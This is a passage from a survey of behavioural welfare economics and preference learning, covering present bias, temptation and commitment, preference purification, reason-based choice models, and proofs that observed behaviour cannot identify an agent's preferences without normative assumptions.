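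This restrains the analyst, but it leaves many conflicts unresolved. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median price was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among those who first received the mug and could then sell it back, although both groups could leave with the same things. Neither group was mistaken about the facts, and it isn't obvious which price is irrational.

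The two prices came from different students, so they don't show that any one student would reverse a choice. But suppose one person would give both prices. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, and the rule doesn't rank it against $5. Bernheim accepts such ranges, which can be enough for a decision. A giveaway that costs $2 per mug is worth it at either price, and one that costs $9 per mug isn't worth it at either.

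### Present bias

Timing produces conflicts that are harder to live with, because they affect saving, diet and drug use. In the usual model of present bias, a person at time t maximises

u(c_t) + β × [δ × u(c_{t+1}) + δ² × u(c_{t+2}) + …]

where u(c_t) is the utility of what she consumes at time t. The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with delay. The factor β, when it is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion.

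Let β be 0.7 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. She can have a reward worth 100 on a certain day or one worth 120 a week later:

| When she chooses | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the 100 | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 |
| One week before | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 |

She plans to wait, but doesn't when the day comes. Ordinary impatience would not cause this reversal. With β at 1 and δ at 0.7, she would value the rewards at 100 and 84 on the day, and at 70 and 58.8 a week before, so she would choose the 100 both times.

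Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the two rewards. It would rank waiting higher only if the later reward were worth more than 100/0.7, or about 143, because then she would wait even on the day she could take the 100. Many economists want a definite answer and use the long-run criterion, which drops β and measures her welfare using δ alone. By that standard she should wait for the 120.

The case for the long-run criterion is that she makes the plan while temptation is distant. She also takes the same view at every moment but one, since she would choose the 120 whether she decided two weeks ahead or fifty. Bernheim and Rangel offer some support. They prove that if only choices that settle everything at once count, and a person is dividing a budget over her lifetime, the best plans are exactly those she would pick at the very first moment. If that moment is short, this comes close to the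 long-run criterion. But her first self prevails partly because nobody can observe how her later selves would weigh the past against the present, since they can't choose what she has already consumed.

The argument against this is that people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows that this reading fits the choices equally well. Suppose that each week of delay multiplies a reward's true value to her by 0.7, and that anxiety about the distant future makes her give later weeks too much weight when she plans. A week before the 100 is due, it is truly worth 70 to her, and the 120 is worth 0.7² × 120 = 58.8. She was therefore right to take the 100 and mistaken when she planned to wait. Bernheim lists further readings, including one in which a patient planner and a short-sighted doer bargain inside her and β measures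 the planner's bargaining power. All these readings predict the same behaviour but have different implications for what is good for her.

Asking the person which of her choices should count doesn't help much. She would answer either in advance, when she is as far from the reward as when she made the plan, or on the day, with the reward in front of her. Bernheim doubts that brain scans could resolve the question either, because the same brain activity is consistent with several of the interpretations. Field studies of social media can estimate β, but an estimate would not show which choice should count.

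### Paying to remove a temptation

Some people act against their own later choices, for instance by not keeping biscuits in the house. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled such behaviour in 2001. A person first picks a menu and later picks an item from it. Each item x has a value u(x), which is how good she thinks it is beforehand, and a temptation v(x). A menu M is worth

W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

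where x and y range over the items on the menu. The second term is the pull of the most tempting item, which costs her something if she resists it.

Say the lentils have a value of 10 and no temptation, while the stew has a value of 6 and a temptation of 3. A menu with only lentils is worth 10 to her. If both dishes are on the menu, she still picks lentils, because 10 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. She would pay up to 3 to have the stew taken off it. Another customer who isn't tempted by stew would eat the same lentils every day but pay nothing to have the stew removed. Only their choices between menus show the difference between the two customers.

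If the stew's temptation were 5 instead, she would give in, since 6 + 5 is more than 10. A record of her lunches would then suggest that she prefers stew, but her willingness to pay for a menu without it would show that she preferred lentils beforehand.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, applies this model to machines that learn what people want. A learner that ignores temptation cannot recover the preferences a person has before she is tempted. Milli gives an algorithm that recovers them from comparisons between menus. The number of comparisons it needs for n items grows in proportion to n² log n, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough. The method assumes that people foresee their own temptation. Someone who wrongly expects to resist the stew won't prefer a menu without it, and will look like someone who isn't tempted.

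Commitment can also prevent Bernheim and Rangel's rule from ranking a larger payment above a smaller one. Suppose the person with β = 0.7 can open one of two accounts today. One pays 120 in two weeks but lets her withdraw 100 after one week instead. The other is locked and pays 110 in two weeks. She foresees that she would withdraw the 100 from the first account. That 100 is worth 70 to her today and the locked 110 is worth 77, so she picks the locked account. Because she has chosen 110 when 120 on the same date was available, the rule can no longer rank 120 above 110.

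This is absurd, so Bernheim and Rangel leave out choices that unfold in stages and count only those that settle everything at once. This ranks 120 above 110 again, but it doesn't resolve the original conflict, because she would still choose differently depending on whether she settled the matter a week ahead or on the day.

Menu choices also have limits as evidence of welfare. Bernheim describes a man who splits a prize fairly with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happiest if someone else imposed an unfair split in his favour. But if he can choose between dividing the prize himself and having the unfair split imposed, he is still responsible for the result, so he may choose the fair split again, and none of his choices would reveal what suits him best. Someone who pays to remove a temptation shows that she expects it and disapproves of it in advance, but a critic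 of the long-run criterion can reply that her disapproval is the mistake.

### The rational agent inside

Preference purification, Hausman's term, is a more ambitious programme than Bernheim and Rangel's. Its supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on had she not made them, and measure her welfare by how well she satisfies those preferences. The reconstructed preferences resemble the idealised preferences discussed earlier, but the errors removed are mainly ones that psychologists have found in experiments.

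Infante and colleagues trace the idea in the work of Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In Sunstein and Thaler's example, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Since she has to put something in front, they think she should arrange the food to make customers better off by their own judgment. They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

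According to Infante and colleagues, this supposes that each person contains a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that keeps her from getting what she wants. Behavioural economists study the shell in detail, but they assume the agent is rational without explaining how she thinks.

In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, so something seems to be wrong with these choices. But a worker could become consistent by always choosing an apple or by always choosing a Mars bar, so removing the inconsistency doesn't show which she really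 prefers.

Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that pays more than necessary has made a mistake. The analyst can identify that mistake by comparing prices, without relying on the customer's psychology, but has no comparable way to rank apples and Mars bars.

The objection is strongest against the requirement of complete self-control. The purifier can't imagine the customer with perfect self-control without already knowing whether the plan or the impulse reflects her real self, which is the question purification was meant to answer. The objection is weaker against correcting plain ignorance, because the cook needs only the customer's choices on other days to conclude that she would have taken the stew if she had known it was available.

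Infante and colleagues aimed some of their criticism at Hausman, but in a later reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Philosophers usually take structural rationality to mean that a person's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. A purifier could then look for the consistent ranking that best fits a person's attitudes, without claiming that it was inside her all along. But several rankings may fit equally well, as the snack example suggests.

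### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden proposes that we stop asking which of a person's conflicting choices is best for her. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A contractarian asks which arrangements people could each accept as being to their own advantage, instead of what a benevolent planner should do for them. In Sugden's view, it is to people's advantage to have more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. A canteen that sells stew and lentils is therefore better for the customer than one that sells only stew, even if she chooses differently under different posters.

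The proposal does not suit people who pay to have an option removed. A week after she buys a locked account, she has fewer options than she would have had without it, even though, as Sugden's defenders could say, the chance to buy it was itself an opportunity at the time. It is also unclear how to compare menus when neither contains all of the other's options. A menu of stew and lentils may offer her more than a menu of three soups, but the analyst can't say so without knowing something about what she likes.

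Bernheim answered Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), where he also identifies limitations of the opportunity approach. He had already responded to the charge about the inner agent in earlier work, arguing that his framework doesn't need one. He thinks people probably have no complete ranking stored in their heads. On this view, they experience many things at once and combine them into an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question. They may combine them differently on different occasions without making a mistake. The rule can still be applied, even to someone who chooses by habit or from a checklist.

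Bernheim gives several reasons to defer to choices even when they don't express a settled preference. Choices may be imperfect evidence of well-being, but there may be no better evidence, and a choice that nobody can reverse without misleading or coercing the person is probably good evidence. One can also hold, as Nozick does, that people have a right to decide about their own lives, whether or not they decide well.

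This is a good answer to the charge that behavioural welfare economics must suppose a hidden rational self, but it sometimes gives no guidance. If the cafeteria's customers know what is on offer and still take whatever is in front, Bernheim's rule gives the director no reason to put the apples there rather than the Mars bars. Sugden would have her keep both on sale. A purifier could tell her which to put in front, but only after deciding what her customers really want.

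## Formal models of preferences that follow reasons

The cafeteria's director could ask her customers why they choose what they do. The theories discussed so far use customers' reasons at most to sort good choices from bad ones, as when a customer takes lentils because she thinks the stew has sold out. Other theorists have built reasons into their models, so that a person's preferences change when her reasons do.

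### Knowing a fact and caring about it

A motivating reason is a consideration that affects what someone prefers. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, is one that ought to affect their preferences, whether or not it does. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe a policymaker who favours invading an oil-producing country because the invasion would make oil cheap. Cheap oil explains his preference, but it would justify the invasion under hardly any theory of just war. If he later defends the invasion with better reasons that did not affect his decision, he is rationalising.

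Learning a fact also differs from coming to care about one. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) reject the standard view in economics and political science that people's basic preferences never change, and that people change their minds about particular options only because they learn something new. The standard view fits a canteen customer who finds out how the beef supplier keeps its cattle, but not one who has known for years and only now begins to mind. It also doesn't fit a businessman who survives a plane crash and then gives up making money to devote himself to charity, although he knew all along that charities help people.

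Dietrich and List leave open how a known fact comes to motivate someone. The customer may never have thought of dishes as differing in how the animals lived. She may have known that they differed but had no vivid sense of what such a life is like. Or she may have understood it well but not had it in mind at the counter. A label would suit the first case, a visit to the farm the second, and a reminder the third.

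### One weighing relation, changing motives

The model that Dietrich and List (2010) set out in *Where do preferences come from?* starts from the properties of options. At any time, only some properties motivate a person. Call the set of these M, and let M(x) be the properties in M that option x has. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks bundles of properties. She considers x at least as good as y exactly when it ranks x's bundle at least as high:

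x ≿_M y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

The set M can change from one day to the next, but the weighing relation stays the same.

Suppose the canteen serves its beef as a burger, and only two properties can ever motivate the customer: T, that a dish tastes rich, and W, that no animal suffered for it. The burger has only T and the lentils have only W. Her weighing relation is

{T, W} > {W} > {T} > ∅

where ∅ is the empty bundle.

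| What motivates her | Burger's bundle | Lentils' bundle | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | {T} | ∅ | Burger |
| Taste and animal welfare | {T} | {W} | Lentils |

For ten weeks only taste motivates her, and she chooses the burger. Then animal welfare begins to motivate her as well, and she chooses the lentils. Her preference between the dishes has reversed, but her ranking of the bundles has not changed.

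Two axioms support the model:

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties begin to motivate her, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation generates all of a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy both axioms. The proof assumes that if M and M′ are both possible sets of motivating properties, then so is their intersection.

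The axioms keep her ranking of two bundles from depending on her state of mind. Suppose one pair of dishes reduces to the bundles {T} and {W} when M motivates her, and another pair reduces to the same bundles when M′ does. If only the properties common to M and M′ motivated her, the two pairs would still have matching bundles, so by axiom 1 she would rank them alike. Moving from the common properties to M adds nothing that either dish in the first pair has, so by axiom 2 her ranking of that pair stays the same. The same holds for the second pair and M′, so she ranks the first pair under M as she ranks the second under M′.

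Axiom 2 has apparent counterexamples. In one, a man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which puts him in such a refined mood that he prefers the vegan restaurant, though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that a further property must also have begun to motivate him, namely the sophistication of the food, which the vegan restaurant offers. That may well be true of him, but if a theorist can always add another property, no counterexample will ever require giving up the axiom.

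The customer may also have cared about animals all along and only later come to weigh their welfare above taste. In that case her weighing relation has changed, and Dietrich and List take no position on whether deliberation can change it. Her choices between burger and lentils would be the same under either explanation. The canteen could have told the two explanations apart in the first ten weeks by offering a mushroom burger as rich as the beef one. She would have been indifferent between the two burgers if animal welfare didn't yet motivate her, and would have chosen the mushroom burger if it did but taste outweighed it.

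### Predicting choices among new options

A customer's ranking of burger and lentils contains no information about a dish the customer has never seen. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) point out that classical choice theory generally has this weakness, and that describing options by their properties helps because new options often recombine properties of old ones.

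Suppose taste and animal welfare both motivate her now. The canteen adds a rich curry made with battery chicken. Its bundle is {T}, the same as the burger's, so she should rank it below the lentils. A bland tofu salad has the bundle {W}, so she should like it exactly as much as the lentils and more than the burger. (In reality she might prefer one to the other for its texture, which would show that the list of properties was too short.)

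The mushroom burger is harder to predict because its bundle, {T, W}, never appeared in her past choices, which show only that she ranks {T} above ∅ and {W} above {T}. To predict that she will prefer the mushroom burger to the lentils, the observer must assume that the weighing relation is separable, meaning that a richer taste counts for a dish whatever its other properties. The simplest separable relation adds up weights. With a weight of 1 for T and 2 for W, the mushroom burger scores 3, the lentils 2 and the beef burger 1. But some people who give up meat are put off by anything that tastes like it. For them, a rich, meaty taste counts in favour of a dish only if it is meat, so the prediction fails.

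Extrapolation can even produce a contradiction. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars, each of which has exactly two of the properties fast, big and green. A buyer's ranking of these cars can be transitive whichever properties motivate him, even though the weighing relation behind his rankings is circular, with fast above big, big above green, and green above fast. If someone then sold cars with only one of these properties each, and all three properties motivated the buyer, the old relation would imply circular preferences over the new cars, which the model rules out.

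Knowing the reasons behind a preference can matter even more when circumstances change. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of American law, which traditionally held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that people favoured unlimited ownership upwards would have expected them to let farmers ban flights, but knowing that people mainly wanted security in using their land, one could have seen that high-altitude flights hardly threatened it.

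Dietrich and List also cover choices that depend on the menu by allowing relational properties, which an option has only in a given context, such as being the politest choice on offer. These properties account for Erna's refusal of the last apple, but they also bring back the problem that an observer can redescribe options however he likes. If the theorist is completely free to say what motivated the customer each day, the model fits every possible record of her choices between two dishes. Limiting that freedom makes the model testable. If at most three properties can motivate her at a time, she can sort dishes into at most 2³ = 8 levels, so a strict ranking of nine dishes would refute the assumption. The theorist could also specify in advance which situations bring which properties to mind.

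### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable over time and much the same from person to person, and that economists should explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and accumulated experience. In their model, people want goods for what they can produce from them with time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour gives her more appreciation and she listens more, though her taste for appreciation hasn't changed. On this account, Callard's student, who works at learning to love symphonies, would be acquiring a skill and not a new value.

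The thesis encourages economists to look for a cause before they say that somebody's tastes changed, because a change in tastes can too easily explain anything. Its implications for the canteen customer are less clear. She mostly ate beef for ten weeks, so experience should have made her better at enjoying it. Stigler and Becker would need a different cause, such as a higher price or something she learned about the meat.

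Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain every change in preference. Someone who learns by the usual rules of probability can become convinced only of possibilities she was already aware of. Learning also tends to go in one direction, so it doesn't easily explain why a person switches back and forth between two preferences, unless the theorist adds a great many finely distinguished outcomes. A person who expected only to become better informed would have no reason to restrict her future choices, yet an alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he expects the appeal of wine to reverse his preference once he is inside.

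Choices can therefore be evidence against particular versions of the fixed-taste thesis. If the canteen customer now prefers lentils because of her experience with them, a long break from eating them should weaken that preference, whereas a preference based on concern for the cattle could easily survive the break. An observer could test whether she switched because she learned how the cattle live by offering her bets on their living conditions before and after the switch. If she accepted the same odds both times, she probably learned nothing relevant.

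A determined defender of fixed tastes can answer each result by adding a more durable skill or some other fact that the person learned. Fixed tastes can even explain the alcoholic's choices, since the menu model in the previous section gives him a constant dislike of resisting temptation. Dietrich and List show how to restate their own model with fixed tastes. They treat M(x) as the option as the person perceives it, and the weighing relation as her fixed preference among perceived options. The formula stays the same, so the two versions fit exactly the same choices. Dietrich and List think we may need psychology to decide between them.

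### The best choice one can defend

The models above assume that the properties they include are the ones that motivate the person. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, considers people who choose options they can defend. Each person has a true preference and a set of justifiable preferences, which are those he thinks a good and reasonable person might have. From each menu, he first selects the options that rank highest under at least one justifiable preference. He then picks the one he truly likes best among them.

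Ridout applies this to an experiment that Melvin Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. Participants chose between two rooms showing films, one of them empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair. When the films differed, most chose the empty room. When both rooms showed the same film, most did not. Ridout imagines one participant who chooses as follows:

| On offer | His choice |
|---|---|
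| Film 1 alone, film 2 alone | Film 1 alone |
| Film 1 alone, film 1 in company | Film 1 in company |
| Film 1 in company, film 2 alone | Film 2 alone |

These choices go in a circle, so no single ranking explains them. In Ridout's model, the chooser truly likes film 1 alone best, then film 2 alone, and film 1 in company least. But he thinks no decent person would avoid the stranger when the film is the same, so every justifiable preference ranks film 1 in company above film 1 alone. When the films differ, he can claim to prefer film 2. If all three options are available, the model predicts that he will choose film 2 alone, because he can't defend choosing film 1 alone.

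The central axiom generalises this. If a person likes an option at least as much as the one he picked from a menu, but didn't pick it, then he couldn't defend it there. Removing it from that menu, or from any larger one, must leave his choice unchanged. Ridout shows that an observer who knows a person's true preference can work out from that person's choices which preferences the person considers justifiable. Choices made anonymously or through an agent might reveal the true preference. Even if the observer doesn't know the true preference, choices among as few as three options can refute the model.

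People's stated reasons are then poor evidence of their motives. In an experiment by Michael Norton and colleagues from 2004, participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. They favoured the man both when he had more education and when he had more experience, and each time they cited whichever he had more of. Any one of these explanations would have sounded sincere. (Whether people know their own reasons is a separate matter, which psychologists have tested.)

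The canteen customer may likewise prefer burgers but think she can't defend them in front of a vegetarian colleague. On a day when the cook burns the lentils, she has an excuse and takes the burger. If she ordered by app and ate alone, she might take it every day. But Ridout's model doesn't fit her ten-week record well. It applies to decisions made in isolation, because someone who gives a different excuse each day soon becomes unconvincing.

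### Learning from stated reasons

Despite this problem, explanations contain information that choices lack. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one allocation in writing. The paper compares five methods for estimating how each participant ranked values such as sustainability and economic efficiency. Three of the methods combine choices and explanations, and the other two use only choices or only explanations.

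When a person's written explanation conflicts with her choice, the combined methods give priority to the explanation. For example, if she supports a solar subsidy that the researchers associate with sustainability but writes only about saving money, the methods lower the estimate of how much sustainability matters to her. The researchers justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating.

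Addressing such conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. But the evaluators couldn't see the participants' motives either, so this shows that the methods interpret people more as other people do, not that they identify people's motives. In Norton's experiment, giving priority to the explanation would have meant treating an excuse as a value. Liscio and colleagues also proposed asking participants to clarify, starting with those whose choices and explanations diverged most. Choosing whom to ask in this way did not work substantially better than standard methods.

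*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a program that lets people correct what it infers from their choices. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but a statistical model of the choice gives no reason to favour the first explanation. The researchers therefore had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into a short list of dimensions. For moral dilemmas there were ten, including one that runs from "public" to "private". The program fits a weight for each dimension to a person's choices. After each choice, it shows her in plain words what it would infer, for instance that she loves emotional films. She can reject the statement or, in another version, change it to "like" or "indifferent". The final weights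 are a compromise between her choices and her corrections.

In two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449, restricting the program to these dimensions improved its predictions of choices it hadn't seen. The corrections improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles to those of other methods. The better predictions after correction are some evidence that people weren't merely describing themselves flatteringly. But someone who wants to look good may adjust both her choices and her profile.

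The method relies on the static-preference assumption because it uses one set of weights for all of a person's choices. It also treats reasons as separable by adding up weighted dimensions. A reason that the language model didn't generate gets no dimension of its own, and the person can't correct a statement that she never sees.

### Evaluative concepts and social roles

Asking for reasons doesn't reveal what people mean by them. Two customers may both call a dish "healthy" when one is thinking of vitamins and the other of feeling light in the afternoon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to learn such evaluative concepts and treat them as inputs to a person's decisions. They also want to model how people weigh these concepts against each other, and why they sometimes don't.

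Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes some of the same researchers, develop this idea in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They call for "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about together with their justifications. A preference ranking can record that someone puts her health first, but not that she does so to be there for her children. The Dietrich–List model also includes the property that motivates her, but not why that property matters to her. Written principles, such as those developers give chatbots, can include such reasons, though Edelman and colleagues object that plain text has no fixed structure, so a slogan can be mistaken for a value.

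Thick models should separate lasting values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms, and apply values to unfamiliar cases. They should also distinguish a change of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. The researchers describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They object, as earlier critics did, that laundering preferences requires a prior view of what is good for people. Their own approach has much the same problem, because a rule about what can count as a value is also a normative judgment, and someone who defends an unjust custom may have an elaborate justification for it.

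Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, because people's preferences change and depend on context, an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role rather than to satisfy preferences. They say everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant, much as a good doctor doesn't simply do whatever her patient would choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare all the options on a single scale.

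This would help with some of the canteen's problems. An assistant that orders lunch might only have to ask before buying a year's supply, tell the customer the truth about the beef, and not try to change her tastes for the canteen's profit. It wouldn't have to decide whether her old or new preference was the real one. But it would still need to learn her preferences to bring her something she wants, because the role only limits what it may do with them. Negotiation also might not produce good standards, since the customer, the canteen and the beef supplier may want different things from the assistant and have unequal bargaining power.

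## Proofs of what observed choices cannot settle

An assistant that orders the canteen customer's lunch can learn what she wants only from what she does, including what she says when asked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even with enough data to predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation, the assistant could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses.

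### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning ability, habits and biases. Her policy π is the complete list of what she does in every situation, and a planner and a reward function fit it if

p(R) = π

Suppose the customer always takes lentils over stew. At least three pairs fit:

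| Planner | Reward for lentils | Reward for stew | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the dish with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Lentils |
| Takes the dish with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Lentils |
| Takes lentils out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Lentils |

All three pairs predict her choices equally well. But a cook who wanted to please her should serve lentils if the first is true and stew if the second is. If the third is true, it doesn't matter what he serves.

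The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. She might pay extra for lentils, cross town for them and say she loves them. Someone with the opposite reward function who always chose the lowest-scoring action would do the same, because paying and talking are also behaviour.

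Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, which arise even when the observer knows that a person chooses perfectly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three: a reward function that scores everything the same makes all behaviour optimal, multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the same behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions. Changing the scale is harmless, and observing the person in other environments can help with the rest. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if people choose with a known kind of noise, two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. But the observer has to know the planner, because otherwise the rival pairs in the table make the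 same predictions in every environment.

A cautious helper can't fully protect himself against this ignorance either. Suppose the cook knows only that each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If he serves lentils, the other dish may be worth as much as 2 more to her. If he tosses a coin, his worst-case expected loss is still 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes his loss at least half the largest possible.

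Armstrong and Mindermann want to know what entitles an observer to rule out explanations that nobody seriously believes, such as that the customer is trying to eat the lunches she likes least.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then show how to build three pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be:

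1. The planner follows her policy out of habit, and every reward is zero.
2. The planner takes whatever earns the most reward immediately, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
3. The planner takes whatever earns the least, and the rewards in the second pair are all reversed.

Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to produce it. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to a program that produces her behaviour, so none is much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

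Taking running time into account doesn't change much. The habit takes no longer to run than her policy. The second pair is slow if the planner has to check every dish on the menu, since each check means working out what she would do, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can skip the repeated checks. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because one of the two is very simple in each of the three pairs.

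This shows that the three pairs are simple. To show that an observer would choose one of them over the true pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be more complex, which they only conjecture. One of their arguments is that the true pair must contain a lot of detail about people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's wants from their behaviour and haven't found one.

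These arguments are weak. They show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by computing what the person wants and how she plans. Similar reasoning would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since someone could describe the universe as a complete list of events with no laws, and physicists have not found a short recipe for discovering the laws. Most people would reject that conclusion.

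The case of the reversed reward function doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the true pair is (p, R), then (−p, −R) fits the observed choices equally well, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. The pairs differ only by two minus signs, so even if favoring simpler pairs ruled out the habit, it would barely distinguish what the customer wants from the opposite.

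Favouring shorter programs doesn't settle whether the true pair is more likely than its reverse, because program length depends on the programming language, and the observer can't tell from the customer's lunch choices which language to use. If the minus signs add 5 bits in one language, and each extra bit halves a theory's probability, the true pair is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as its reverse. In a language built around minimising, the reversed pair could be the shorter one.

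### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. One such assumption is that people are rational, which excludes both the habit and the perverse chooser. A less strict one is that people are noisily rational.

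Another kind concerns what happens inside the chooser. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only two particular cards in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he has the two cards. The two reward functions are opposites, and she acts rationally under both. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would settle which reward function she has only if the variable called "cards" stood for the cards, and finding the equivalent of variables in a human brain is much harder.

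A post on the Alignment Forum, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, makes a similar point about programs. A simple rule could search an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that uses the scores to choose actions, then report the first part as the reward function. The rule could be far shorter than the reward functions it finds. It would find nothing in a human brain, though, and the post offers only the hope that a more complicated rule would work on people.

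People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But they also cite evidence that this agreement is limited. In one study, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An engineer who builds in people's assumptions therefore has to choose whose to use.

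### Building biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an algorithm that makes such assumptions explicit. It calculates how probable each of many models of a person is, given what the person did. The models differ in the person's utilities and beliefs, how random their choices are, and how steeply they discount the future. Some models include present bias, which is called naive if the person doesn't foresee their own temptation and sophisticated if they do.

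In their example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop just before she reaches it. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she walked further than she needed to. The algorithm infers that she either chose very randomly or was naive about temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop Alice went into, as a sophisticated planner would.

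Suppose that Alice divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d, and that a doughnut is worth 6 to her. The nearer branch is three steps from her starting point and the café is five. When she sets out, the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the café as a sixth of its value. She heads for the café, so it must be worth more than 6 × 1.5 = 9. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café, one step further on, as half its value. She goes in, so the café is worth less than 12. If these assumptions are right, her walk shows that she values the café at between 9 and 12, which is more than the doughnut she chose.

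Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the walker preferred the café. They then rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, participants who had not seen this evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than they mentioned mistaken beliefs (such as not knowing about the nearer shop) or a liking for one branch over the other. The algorithm also rated these explanations above temptation.

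In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 27 of the participants (54%) thought so, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. This is reasonable evidence that people don't simply count visits, but it only weakly supports the idea that they reason as the algorithm does.

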